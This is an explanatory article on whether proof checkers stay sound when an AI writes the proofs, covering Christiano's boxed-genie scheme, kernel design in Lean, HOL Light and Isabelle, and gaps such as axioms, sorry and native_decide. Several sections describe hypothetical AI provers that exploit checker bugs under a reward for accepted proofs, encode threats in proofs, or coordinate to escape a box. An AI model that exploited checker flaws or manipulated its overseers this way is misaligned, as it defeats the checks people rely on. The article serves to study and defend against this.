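# Proof checker soundness when an AI writes the proofs

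## Why demanding proofs from an AI shifts trust to the checker

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical statement and a purported proof of it, then accepts or rejects the proof. Both must be written in a formal language, whose grammar and rules of inference are exact enough that nothing depends on the reader's judgement. Most people who use a proof checker do so through a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. Mathematicians use these tools for proofs too long or intricate for a referee to check, and engineers use them to show that a chip or a train controller meets its specification.

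Since about 2010, some writers on AI safety have also suggested that proof checkers might make it safe to use an AI that is far better at mathematics than any person, even if nobody knows whether to trust it. The AI would have to attach a formal proof to every answer, and a simple program would reject any answer whose proof failed the check. The user would then need to trust the program instead of the AI, and a flaw in the program could let a false claim through.

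### Statements, proofs and soundness

Take the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q is true". In formal notation it reads P ∧ Q → Q, where P and Q stand for any two claims. A complete proof has three steps:

1. Assume P ∧ Q.
2. From step 1, infer Q. (Rule: from "X and Y", infer Y.)
3. Step 2 followed from the assumption in step 1, so conclude P ∧ Q → Q. (Rule: if assuming X leads to Y, infer "if X then Y".)

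A record like this, which spells out every step and rule, is called a proof object. People and AI systems rarely write one directly. Instead, they write a script, a shorter list of commands that the proof assistant uses to build the proof object. The checker then compares each step of the object with its list of rules. This check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean or how anyone found the proof. If step 2 had inferred some third claim R, no rule would have allowed it, and the checker would have rejected the proof.

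A checker is sound if, for every statement and every submitted proof, it accepts the proof only when the statement follows from the logic's rules and axioms. A soundness bug is a flaw that breaks this condition. A checker can also wrongly reject a valid proof, which is inconvenient but doesn't let anything false through.

One might hope that a soundness bug would do only local damage, say by letting through a single wrong theorem in an obscure corner of algebra. Usually it does far more. Suppose the checker has accepted a contradiction, and let A be any statement at all:

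1. P and not-P. (The accepted contradiction.)
2. P or A. (Because P holds.)
3. A. (Because not-P rules out the first alternative.)

The argument works for any statement A. It could be the Riemann hypothesis, its negation, or the claim that a certain program never deletes its user's files. Logicians write False for a standard contradictory statement, and a proof of it that the checker accepts is called a "proof of False". Anyone who has one can prove everything else by valid steps. A less dramatic error often has the same effect, because if the checker accepts one wrong theorem whose negation has an ordinary proof, the two together make a contradiction.

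### An untrusted AI that answers with proofs

Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, set out the idea as a thought experiment on the forum LessWrong. A genie much more intelligent than all human scientists combined wants to destroy civilization. It is in a bottle and can speak only through a filter that the bottle's owner programs. The owner has leverage because he can either release the genie into another world or destroy it, and the genie cares about this more than anything else. Christiano argues that the owner could safely get the genie to solve any problem where a program can recognise a solution, such as finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

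Christiano argues that the filter should not let every valid proof through, because a theorem has many valid proofs and the genie might pick one that also encodes a threat that tricks the owner into giving it more influence. He therefore cuts the filter's output to a single bit, proof or no proof, and has the filter report after exactly ten minutes so that the genie cannot signal through timing. The owner can still recover a whole proof from single bits. He asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. He then asks further genies for a proof of that length that begins with 0, or with 1, and continues through the string bit by bit. This takes about two questions per bit, though Christiano estimates that a cleverer variant would need only about 80 questions for a proof of length a trillion. The owner ends up with the shortest proof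 the genies could find, and no genie could choose which proof that was.

The scheme depends on the claim that a genie cannot get the filter to report a proof without supplying one. Christiano took the filter to be perfect, and a commenter, jimrandomh, said the same while defending the scheme: "A perfect proof checker is assumed". Christiano later withdrew the scheme in a note added to the post, but his reason did not concern the filter. Commenters had argued that the genies might coordinate without communicating, with some accepting destruction so that a later one could escape.

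Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, considered the wider class of Oracle AI, meaning an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They held that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, quote at length their warning that an oracle could guess each individual's weaknesses and find the right arguments for granting it power or liberty. A proof checker looks like a good remedy for that, since rhetoric has no effect on a program that only compares steps with rules.

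Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the most restricted version of the proposal. In this unfinished dialogue, Alice keeps adding restrictions to a question-answering AI, and Bob finds a flaw in each version. In her last version, the AI sends proofs of theorems chosen in advance, in the standard axioms of set theory, to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1, after which thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but he objects that it is useless because the hard part in his field is thinking up the theorems. If the AI may suggest those too, it regains a rich channel for influencing its users. Neither considers the possibility that the verifier outputs 1 for an invalid proof.

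Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, turn the thought experiment into a programme for AI development as a whole. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies requirements set by humans, and they would have even inscrutable AI systems supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. They argue that people could validate these proofs whether or not the system that wrote them is aligned with human goals, because proofs can be checked at low cost on extremely reliable hardware. But reliable hardware does not correct errors in the checking software. They also argue that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities. If this holds for software in general, it also holds for proof checkers, so the whole programme depends on the checker being correct.

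### Easy to check, hard to find

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and all of these proposals rely on that difference. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) explains why it exists. Gödel showed that the relation "p is a proof of A" is computable, so a machine can always decide whether a given proof proves a given statement. Turing showed that no machine can decide, for every statement of predicate logic (the basic logic of "all" and "some"), whether a proof exists. It follows that some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If there were a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof, a machine could try every candidate up to that limit and so decide whether a statement is provable, which Turing ruled out.

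Finding a proof by brute force takes far longer than checking it, even when the proof's length is known. In the discussion of Christiano's scheme, jimrandomh estimated that checking a proof of length n takes time proportional to n, while trying every string of that length takes time proportional to n × 2ⁿ. For a 100-bit proof, that is about a hundred steps compared with about 10³². A capable AI would avoid that search somehow, and the user would not have to understand how.

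The same asymmetry suggests where to stop checking. Engineers use tools to verify their products, and then somebody has to verify the tools. Barendregt argues that the last tool must be simple, or the regress never ends, and that it can be simple because a logician can write down the rules of a foundational system from memory in a couple of pages. This idea underlies the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that a small program be able to check proofs independently. Examining a few pages of rules and a short program is far more promising than examining the internals of a large AI system.

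Building a sound checker is still a task, though, and the proposals tend to treat it as done. They depend on a checker that gives the right answer on every input, but ordinary experience shows only that a checker has given the right answer on the inputs people tried. Commenters on Christiano's post raised this problem almost at once. RolfAndreassen objected that the scheme had moved all the difficulty into the filter without removing it. When told that an automated proof checker would do, DSimon asked when anyone had last released a complicated, critical piece of software as bug-free and been right. jimrandomh answered that automated proof checking is very simple and that checkers free of bugs and exploits already exist.

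Another participant, jsteinhardt, estimated that a program as short as a proof checker should have about a 99.9% chance of being free of errors, assuming one error per million lines of code, a rate that seemed achievable. After a reader supplied better data, jsteinhardt corrected the standard for very good code to one error per 10,000 lines. The original figures imply a program of about a thousand lines, which at the corrected rate has roughly a one in ten chance of containing an error.

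Even that figure only estimates how many mistakes the programmers left behind. For most software this is a fair guide to how often things go wrong, because users run into mistakes more or less at random, but a genie would search for them deliberately. The comment partly addressed this by suggesting that the AI be kept ignorant of how the checker works, though it conceded that this would be hard to arrange for an AI with access to outside information.

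Sarma and Hay come closest in this literature to treating a flawed mathematical tool as a safety problem in its own right. They discuss "domain-specific oracles", components that a larger system queries for one kind of task. Their main example is the computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas. They write that flaws in such a component are not inherently risky while people use it only within its own field, but may be dangerous inside a larger and more general AI system, which could exploit them to give its user answers that are difficult to verify. Their argument concerns tools that compute answers, but it applies with more force to a proof checker used to guard against the AI, because the user has agreed to accept the checker's verdict.

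### Honest and adversarial provers

An honest prover wants a valid proof but sometimes makes mistakes, which can do real damage when the machinery is faulty. Barendregt reports on the control software for driverless metro trains in Paris, whose reliability rested on proofs of about 25,000 propositions. A theorem prover supplied the proofs, using extra derivation rules that made it more powerful. Where people took no special care, 2% to 5% of the added rules were flawed and led to incorrect statements. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone. An honest engineer uses a flawed rule only when it happens to fit, and a colleague might become suspicious if the conclusion looks odd.

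An adversarial prover is a source of proofs that gains when its proofs are accepted, whether or not they are valid. Let B be the set of inputs that the checker wrongly accepts. An honest prover submits a member of B only by accident, and if such inputs are a tiny fraction of what people write, this may not happen for years. An adversarial prover needs only one member of B that it can find, so the size of B hardly matters. If a checker has correctly judged a hundred thousand ordinary proofs, that is good evidence that it is reliable with honest provers, but rather weak evidence that it is reliable with adversarial ones.

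The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction, using "honest" for attempts to create a valid proof, allowing for mistakes and bugs, and "malicious" for code that goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious class. An AI can exploit a bug without any ill will. If a developer trains an AI by rewarding it for accepted proofs, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one, and training reinforces whichever the AI finds.

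Under such a reward, the difference between finding and checking can harm the user, because an AI that is good at searching for proofs may also be good at searching for members of B. When the statement is false and the logic is consistent, only a member of B will get it accepted. When the statement is true but very hard to prove, a member of B may be easier to find than a proof.

The procedure in Christiano's bottle looks for the shortest string that the filter accepts. If a short string exploits a bug, the search stops there and never reaches a longer, genuine proof. The threat of destruction also stops helping. In a reply to a commenter, paulfchristiano wrote that a genie who cannot find a solution "has literally no agency", since nothing it could say would make the filter answer yes. But a flawed filter would accept some string that isn't a genuine proof, and a genie with no proof to offer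 has the strongest reason to look for such a string.

Users of proof assistants have only recently had to think this way. In a December message on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) complained that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations, including AI proofs, and no clear guidance on using it to verify a contentious or important theorem. The Lean Language Reference now describes a series of increasingly strict checks and reserves the strictest for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. It also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and even a perfectly sound checker doesn't establish that the statement means what the user intended.

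## How a small kernel checks a proof

The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that decides which proofs to accept. Everything else, including the editor, the search tools and the scripting language, can help produce a proof but can't approve one. Designers try to keep the kernel small so that people can examine it thoroughly. Real kernels run to hundreds or thousands of lines, but a complete checker for a very simple logic fits in ten.

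### A checker in ten lines

The logic has letters such as P and Q, which stand for claims, and one connective, → ("implies"). Its only rule of inference is modus ponens, which allows a step from A and A → B to B. It also has two axiom patterns, which hold for any formulas A, B and C:

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

A proof is a numbered list of formulas, each with a reason. The reason is either AXIOM or MP(i, j), which means the formula follows by modus ponens from the formula on line i and the implication on line j.

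```
check(proof, goal):
    for each line n of the proof, in order:
        F = the formula on line n
        if its reason is AXIOM:
            reject unless F fits one of the two patterns
        else if its reason is MP(i, j), where i and j are earlier lines:
            reject unless line j has the form A → B, and B is F
            reject unless line i is A
        else: reject
    accept if the last line is the goal, otherwise reject
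```

Even P → P needs five lines in this logic:

1. P → ((P → P) → P). (AXIOM, first pattern.)
2. (P → ((P → P) → P)) → ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)). (AXIOM, second pattern.)
3. (P → (P → P)) → (P → P). (MP(1, 2).)
4. P → (P → P). (AXIOM, first pattern.)
5. P → P. (MP(4, 3).)

Now delete the test "reject unless line i is A", which makes sure that the premise matches the implication. Let G be any formula at all, and submit this:

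1. G → (P → G). (AXIOM, first pattern.)
2. P → G. (MP(1, 1).)
3. G. (MP(1, 2).)

The damaged checker accepts this proof, so it accepts every formula. The original checker rejects line 2, because modus ponens needs G itself on an earlier line, and line 1 is only an implication that begins with G.

The damaged checker also accepts every valid proof, including the proof of P → P, so a developer who tested it on a thousand valid proofs would not notice the damage.

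### The de Bruijn criterion

In the late 1960s, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer could check every step. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, into Automath. Because the Automath text supplied the steps, the checking program did not need to be good at finding proofs.

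Barendregt named this principle the "de Bruijn criterion" much later, in a 1997 passage that pqnelson quotes in *On Kernel Size*. He worried that a complicated system might contain software errors, so he wanted proof objects to be public and in a formalism that a reasonably simple checker could handle. He also wanted people to be able to verify the checker "by hand".

Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later gave a fuller definition, which Paulson quotes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). They noted that a proof may take up several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small, because the program only checks that each step obeys one of a few rules. Anyone who doubts the result can run a checker of their own. For Paulson, a co-creator of Isabelle, the main selling point is that somebody who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker, and then has to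 trust only their own program and the logic. A user who receives a proof from an AI is in just this position. However, the criterion requires only that a sceptic could write a checker, so a proof assistant can satisfy it even if nobody has ever written a second one.

### The LCF architecture

Storing every step of a proof takes memory, and computers had very little of it in 1972. Robin Milner was then working on Stanford LCF, an early proof assistant whose proofs easily filled the computer's memory. Paulson notes that the laboratory's computer could address little more than 1 MB, which dozens of researchers shared.

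For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. In his history of the project, Mike Gordon compared this to a lecturer rubbing earlier steps off a small blackboard to make room for later ones. But a theorem stored without its proof looks the same whether or not anyone proved it. Milner solved this with a protected data type, `thm`. The programming language, ML, ensures that only a small set of kernel functions can create values of this type, and each function carries out one rule of inference.

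*HOL Light*, an overview of the proof assistant of that name, describes an inference rule as a function that returns a `thm`. Modus ponens, for instance, takes two theorems and returns the theorem B if they are A → B and A. Otherwise it fails. Users can write any program on top of these functions, with loops and clever searches, and a faulty program will at worst fail to produce the theorem they wanted. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the preface to Edinburgh LCF, which counted not having to store whole proofs as an important practical gain, since large ones "tended to clog up the working space".

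Because an LCF system doesn't normally keep the proof, a sceptic can recheck only the script. Paulson says that such a system delivers no certificate for independent checking, and he treats the architecture as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, however, suggests that an LCF prover satisfies the criterion from a certain point of view, except that the proof exists "only ephemerally" and the kernel checks it as it is created. It adds that a developer can easily modify an LCF kernel to write its proofs out for separate checking. So the two designs differ less in principle than in how people normally use them, though anyone who wants the written proof needs space to store it.

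The soundness of an LCF kernel also depends on the language it is written in, because a program that could forge a value of type `thm` would not need to prove anything. HOL Zero is another small LCF system. Its author wrote, in a mailing-list thread that opens with a message from Schmalz, that he hoped to move it to Standard ML because that was "a fundamentally more secure language". The language's security matters more when an AI supplies the proof, because a HOL Light script is a program that runs alongside the kernel. A proof object, by contrast, is data that the user's checker can read without running anything the AI wrote.

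Memory is less of an obstacle now, although Paulson, writing on a 32 GB machine, says it is still not hard to run out. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, held about 283,000 theorems in 2026, according to Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. Lean's results page for an independent checker, *Checker "kiota"*, shows that rechecking the whole library took 36.8 minutes and 6.3 GB of memory. de Moura, who created Lean, reports that the memory needed to open Mathlib has fallen from 6 GB to 3 GB. An ordinary laptop has enough memory to open or recheck the library.

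Paulson prefers to add another safeguard by writing scripts that people can read. Neither a protected data type nor an independent checker, which is just more code, will reassure a mathematician who distrusts computers. A readable script can also expose a wrong definition, because the argument then fails to go the way a reader expects. But AI provers are making this safeguard hard to use. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof came to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which is too long for anyone to read.

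### From script to kernel

Lean keeps proof objects, and a short proof shows the route they take. The earlier example, P ∧ Q → Q, looks like this as a Lean script:

```
theorem second (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q := by
  intro h
  exact h.right
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of propositions. The commands after `by` are tactics, small programs that build pieces of a proof. The first assumes P ∧ Q and names the assumption `h`, and the second takes the right-hand half of `h`. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in whatever the user left out, and produces a proof object:

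```
fun (P Q : Prop) (h : And P Q) => And.right P Q h
```

This is a function. Lean's logic treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, so a proof of "if X then Y" is a function that turns proofs of X into proofs of Y. To check the proof, the kernel works out the function's type and compares it with the statement:

1. The constant `And.right` is already in the kernel's table. Its type is "for all propositions a and b, And a b → b".
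2. P and Q are propositions, so the kernel may put them in place of a and b. This gives And P Q → Q.
3. The function therefore needs an argument of type And P Q. The type of `h` is And P Q, so the result has type Q.
4. The whole object takes P, Q and `h` and returns a proof of Q, so its type is "for all P and Q, And P Q → Q". This matches the statement, and the kernel adds `second` to its table.

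Step 3 is the same test that the damaged toy checker lacked.

A single tactic can do far more than these two. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of `simp`, a one-word command that searches for a way to simplify the goal. A successful search produces a proof object that the kernel can check like any other, however long the search took. Naskrecki points out that the elaborator, the tactics and the display code together run to tens of thousands of lines, and that any of them may contain bugs without endangering soundness, as long as the kernel accepts the proof object they produce.

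In *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, Naskrecki builds a small teaching system that separates writing a proof from checking it. The user-facing part keeps a list of goals still to prove. Only the final command, `qed`, can create a theorem. Even when the list is empty, `qed` fails if the proof contains a hole or proves an easier formula than the one the user asked for.

The elaborator also translates the statement to be proved, and the kernel can't check that translation. Paulson imagines a contractor who cheats on a verified operating system by tampering with the way the proof assistant reads or displays formulas. Guarding against this would mean building the proof assistant with the methods of security engineering. That is a reasonable precaution against an AI that gains from having its proofs accepted, though in 2022 Paulson thought it smacked of paranoia.

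### What a kernel for dependent type theory has to check

Lean and Rocq both use dependent type theory, in which a type can mention values. "Lists of length n" is a type for each number n, and "n is even" is also a type, whose values are proofs. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) writes out the rules of Lean's version to prove things about them. Expressions in Lean's theory come in only six kinds: variables, universes, constants, function applications, functions, and "for all" types. The kernel still has five different jobs, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a contradiction.

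The kernel's basic job is to assign a type to every term. If a function f takes arguments of type A, the kernel must check that a has type A before it gives f(a) a type. Without that check, a user could apply the standard theorem "False implies anything" to a proof of a true statement, and so prove anything.

Comparing terms is complicated because two terms can look different and still count as the same. For example, Lean's kernel accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that uses only the rule that everything equals itself, since both sides compute to 4. A kernel that did no computation would still be sound, but it would reject many valid proofs. Computing incorrectly would be much worse, because if 2 + 2 came out as 5, the kernel would accept a one-word proof of 2 + 2 = 5, and a contradiction would soon follow.

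The kernel must compare expressions to decide whether an argument has the right type, and it must check types to make some of those comparisons, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Carneiro therefore uses a single relation for typing and equality, and defines "e has type A" as "e equals itself at type A".

Types have types too, and the kernel has to check them. Lean arranges types in numbered universes, with propositions in universe 0, and each universe belongs to the next one up. If a universe could belong to itself, a user could derive False using Girard's paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Definitions can use a variable for the universe number, so the kernel has to compare formulas such as max(u, v) and check that they agree for all values of the variables.

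Users also define new types by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. These are inductive types, and the kernel has to refuse some of them. Suppose a user declares a type Bad, and the only way to make a value of it is to supply a function from Bad to False:

1. Given any value b of type Bad, take out the function inside it and apply it to b. The result is a proof of False.
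2. Step 1 is itself a function from Bad to False. Call it g.
3. Package g as a value of type Bad, and apply g to that value. This proves False outright.

Kernels block this by rejecting any type whose constructors take functions that have the new type as an input. They also limit what a user may extract from a proof. Naskrecki's *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean* explains why, using the statement "there exists a number with property P". One proof might use the number 0 and another the number 1, but Lean treats the two proofs as equal. If a function could read the number out of a proof, it would return 0 for one and 1 for the other. Since equal inputs must give equal outputs, 0 would equal 1.

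Finally, recursive definitions must terminate. A function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 never returns a value, but if the kernel accepted the equation, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. A proof of False that cites itself is the simplest case of the same mistake, and the toy checker prevents it by requiring that i and j be earlier lines. Rocq's kernel checks that each recursive function calls itself only on smaller inputs. Lean's kernel instead generates a recursor for each inductive type, a general function for going through the type's values step by step, and the elaborator has to translate users' recursive definitions into calls to recursors.

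### How much code people have to trust

HOL Light's kernel does very little of this, so it is short. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts it at about 400 lines of OCaml, and HOL Zero's author puts it at about 500, depending on how lines are counted. He puts most other LCF kernels at a few thousand lines. Metamath, whose basic operation is substituting formulas for variables, has verifiers of a few hundred lines.

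In the early 2000s, Andrew Appel and colleagues built a checker for proofs that machine code is safe to run. Its whole trusted base was under 2,700 lines, including the axioms and the definition of safety, which most other counts leave out. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, has under 5,000 lines.

| Checker | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Short Metamath verifiers | a few hundred lines |
| HOL Light kernel | 400 to 500 lines |
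| Appel and colleagues' checker, with axioms and safety definition | under 2,700 lines |
| Most other LCF kernels, in 2012 | a few thousand lines |
| Nanoda | under 5,000 lines |

Nanoda does the same job as Lean's C++ kernel, so its length gives a rough idea of how much code is needed to check proofs in Lean's logic. Rocq's kernel has a more complicated job. Carneiro writes that Lean's designers chose simpler primitives partly because of periodic reports of soundness bugs caused by the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel.

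pqnelson tries to calculate how short a kernel must be before one could expect it to have no bugs. Assuming 20 bugs per thousand lines, a rate programmers use informally, pqnelson gets an upper limit of 441 lines. But this method counts a program as short enough if zero is within three standard deviations of the expected number of bugs. At the assumed rate, a 441-line program has almost nine expected bugs and about a 1 in 7,000 chance of having none.

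The estimated chance of an error depends far more on the assumed error rate than on the statistics. At one error per 10,000 lines, the figure jsteinhardt settled on in the discussion of Christiano's genie, a 500-line kernel has about a 5% chance of containing an error and a 5,000-line checker about 39%. That rate doesn't come from proof checkers, which are written with unusual care, and many errors in a kernel don't affect soundness. Still, at any plausible rate, a tenfold increase in code meaningfully raises the risk.

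### Why kernels grow

A kernel can grow even when its designers want it small, as Lean's did. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost everything else but kept the kernel and extended it, largely for performance, and some soundness bugs got in.

One of the additions was arithmetic on large numbers. In the pure logic, a million is zero with the successor function applied a million times, and adding two such numbers means working through one of them one successor at a time. The Lean 4 kernel can instead compute the sum with ordinary computer arithmetic. This is much faster, but the arithmetic code then becomes part of the trusted base. Another addition, primitive projections, lets the kernel take a field out of a record without using a recursor.

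Nested inductive types make the system more expressive by letting a new type appear inside another type in its own definition. For example, each node of a tree can hold a list of trees. To accept such a type, the kernel has to construct an auxiliary type and check that too. The notes for a July release (Lean, 2026) trace one soundness bug to incomplete handling of nested inductive types.

Most of the new features are in principle abbreviations for things a user could write out under the old rules. The two exceptions Carneiro identifies are nested inductive types and a rule that equates a record with the record rebuilt from its fields. His earlier work had shown that Lean is consistent if standard set theory, with some extra assumptions about very large sets, is consistent. These two features changed the theory enough that the proof no longer applies directly.

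### The dispute over what belongs in a kernel

Paulson questioned this approach in July 2026 in a post on his blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* The post responded to a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He argued that only systems that keep proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel, and asked whether they could manage with much simpler machinery for recursive functions.

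Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light offer inductive types and recursive functions, but their kernels contain no special rules for them. When a user asks for a type of trees, a program outside the kernel constructs a suitable set, defines the type from it, and proves that it has the expected properties of trees. The kernel checks every step of that proof using its ordinary rules. The program may be long and intricate, but a bug in it normally just makes the definition fail, whereas the same bug inside a kernel could yield a proof of False. This is the best reason for a small kernel, and it doesn't depend on estimates of bugs per line.

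The drawback is that calculation becomes slow. A million-step calculation takes at least a million inferences in HOL Light. Lean's kernel can run the same calculation while comparing two terms, and the proof object needs only a few symbols. If Lean had to record each step, its proofs would fill the memory, as Milner's did. That probably explains much of the pattern Paulson noticed, since the designers of a system that stores its proofs have a strong reason to leave calculations out of them and have the kernel redo them.

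Andrej Bauer defends this practice in *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps*, a 2016 post on the blog Mathematics and Computation, and would take it further. He calls it a design error to encode a computation as a chain of equations. He argues that one should verify a computation independently by running it again, and that a kernel should be able to run general programs that users write. Anyone who doesn't trust their computer to compute correctly has no reason to trust it to verify proofs.

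One commenter, Neel, answered "Certainly not!" He wanted the kernel to compute only by normalization, a restricted process that always finishes, so that it could always decide whether a term has a given type. Bauer replied that a kernel doesn't need to terminate on every input.

Bauer asks whether a user's program could corrupt the kernel or make it do something bad, and answers that safety theorems about programming languages deal with this. He also notes that a wrong result often does no harm, because the kernel checks it afterwards. Both answers are reasonable for honest users. With an AI prover, though, the program comes from the party that gains from corrupting the kernel, so the safety theorem would have to hold for the actual implementation and not only for the language's formal definition.

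How much a checker's speed matters depends on the proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that nanoda checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 28 minutes on 80 threads. A checker ten times slower would have needed less than five hours on the same machine, which is acceptable for a result of that importance. Small kernels have also checked proofs that require very heavy calculation. Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project, which ran from 2003 to 2014, checked his proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, mostly in HOL Light. But a tenfold slowdown would repeatedly delay a developer who rechecks a whole library after every change, and for some calculations, proving each step is far more than ten times slower than running a program.

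The prover Milawa avoids part of this trade-off. It starts with a kernel of about 1,700 lines, and users can replace its proof checker with a faster one while the system is running. The original kernel must first accept a proof that the replacement approves only formulas the original could have proved.

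## Axioms, placeholders and compiled code: proofs accepted with something missing

A kernel with no bugs can still accept a theorem that nobody has proved. When Lean's kernel checked the proof of P ∧ Q → Q, it looked up `And.right` in its table and used the type listed there. The kernel checks a theorem's proof once, when the theorem enters that table, but an axiom enters with only a statement. Later proofs can cite either in the same way, so the kernel's acceptance of a theorem shows only that the theorem follows from the axioms in the table.

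Lean's command `#print axioms` shows which axioms a theorem depends on. It searches the theorem's proof object, then the proofs of everything cited there, and so on, and lists every axiom it meets. If a lemma uses an axiom, the Lean Language Reference explains, the axiom also appears in the report for every theorem that uses the lemma. Three axioms are enough for ordinary mathematics:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
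- `Quot.sound` lets users treat related values as equal. Someone who builds fractions out of pairs of whole numbers, for example, needs (1, 2) and (2, 4) to give the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` produces a value of any type that has at least one, without a method for computing it.

Lean's manual includes `sorryAx` among its seven "standard axioms", although it proves any statement. Someone checking an AI's proof should therefore question every axiom the proof uses except `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, even if the manual lists it as standard.

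### Placeholders

People seldom write a long formal proof in order. They state the lemmas they expect to need, check that the main theorem follows, and prove the lemmas later. Until then, a placeholder fills each gap. Lean's placeholder is the word `sorry`, which the elaborator turns into a use of `sorryAx`:

```
theorem euler (n : Nat) : Nat.Prime (n * n + n + 41) := by
  sorry

theorem prime_1681 : Nat.Prime 1681 := euler 40
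```

The first theorem, that n² + n + 41 is always prime, holds for every n from 0 to 39, so it is tempting to leave its proof for later. It fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The second theorem is therefore false, although its proof uses the first one correctly.

Lean's editor shows a warning for `euler` but puts blue double check marks next to `prime_1681`. According to the Lean Language Reference, these marks mean that the theorem itself contains no placeholder, but a lemma it depends on may still contain one. The axiom report for `prime_1681` does list `sorryAx`. A tactic error that leaves a proof incomplete produces the same entry.

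The report doesn't show which lemma is unfinished, which can be a nuisance in a large project. Carneiro (2025) raised a similar problem with compiled code in *ofReduceBool and all that*. Shreyas Srinivas later complained about Veil, a tool that by default has an outside solver check certain theorems and then inserts them into the Lean file with `sorry` in place of a proof. Veil's users have to work out which placeholders came from the tool and which they left themselves.

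In Rocq (formerly Coq), the command `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and adds its statement as an axiom. The command `Print Assumptions`, described in the Coq manual's chapter *Vernacular commands*, lists the axioms, parameters and variables a theorem relies on. Each unfinished lemma appears in that list under its own name, so it is easier to find than in Lean.

Isabelle doesn't normally store proofs, so it can't search them. Instead, its `sorry` calls an oracle, a function that can create a theorem without using the inference rules. Isabelle's reference manual describes the result as "tainted". Theorems derived from it are tainted too, and the command `thm_oracles` displays the taint. Outside interactive work, Isabelle accepts `sorry` only if the user turns on the `quick_and_dirty` option.

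### Added axioms

Users can also declare axioms of their own. Two lines of Lean show what can go wrong:

```
axiom div_same : ∀ n : Nat, n / n = 1
theorem anything (A : Prop) : A := absurd (div_same 0) (by decide)
```

The axiom looks like school arithmetic, but it should have excluded zero. Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so that division always has a value. The axiom implies that 0 / 0 = 1, while `decide` proves by computation that it isn't. `absurd` takes these two contradictory results and returns a proof of A, which can be any proposition. The kernel correctly accepts `anything`, because A follows from the axiom. The axiom report for `anything`, and for every theorem proved from it, lists `div_same`.

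Lean's own developers made a mistake of this kind in October 2023. They wanted an axiom that would only appear in reports, as a label for proofs that rely on compiled code, but they stated it as False, from which any statement can be proved. Carneiro (2023) soon noted in *soundness bug*, a discussion he had started, that automated proof search was using the new axiom. The developers agreed to replace it with an axiom that states True, which works equally well as a label and proves nothing new.

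An added axiom can also be deliberate and reasonable, as when someone declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom to study its consequences. It is safer to write "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then ..." in the theorem itself, because anyone who reads the statement can then see the assumption without running an axiom report.

### Native evaluation

A third route starts from the slowness of calculation inside the kernel. Suppose a proof needs the fact that some large number is prime. Lean's kernel can run a primality test step by step according to the rules of the logic, but this takes far longer than running the same test as machine code. The tactic `native_decide` therefore takes a shortcut:

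1. It finds a program that returns true only if the claim holds.
2. Lean compiles the program and runs it.
3. If the program returns true, the tactic adds an axiom stating that it does.
4. The kernel checks that the claim follows from this axiom.

The kernel never checks whether the axiom in step 3 is true. A bug in an ordinary tactic normally just makes the proof fail, but a bug in the program that `native_decide` runs can cause a false statement to be accepted as an axiom.

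The speed matters a lot to some users. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) asked how to check AI proofs that use the shortcut. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, replied that the speedup was several orders of magnitude. His main example was checking the output of SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a large logical formula true. If there is no way, the solver can supply a certificate showing this, which may run to hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. Lean's tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about binary numbers of fixed length, checks such certificates with compiled code. Its users have to trust the code that checks the certificate, but not the solver.

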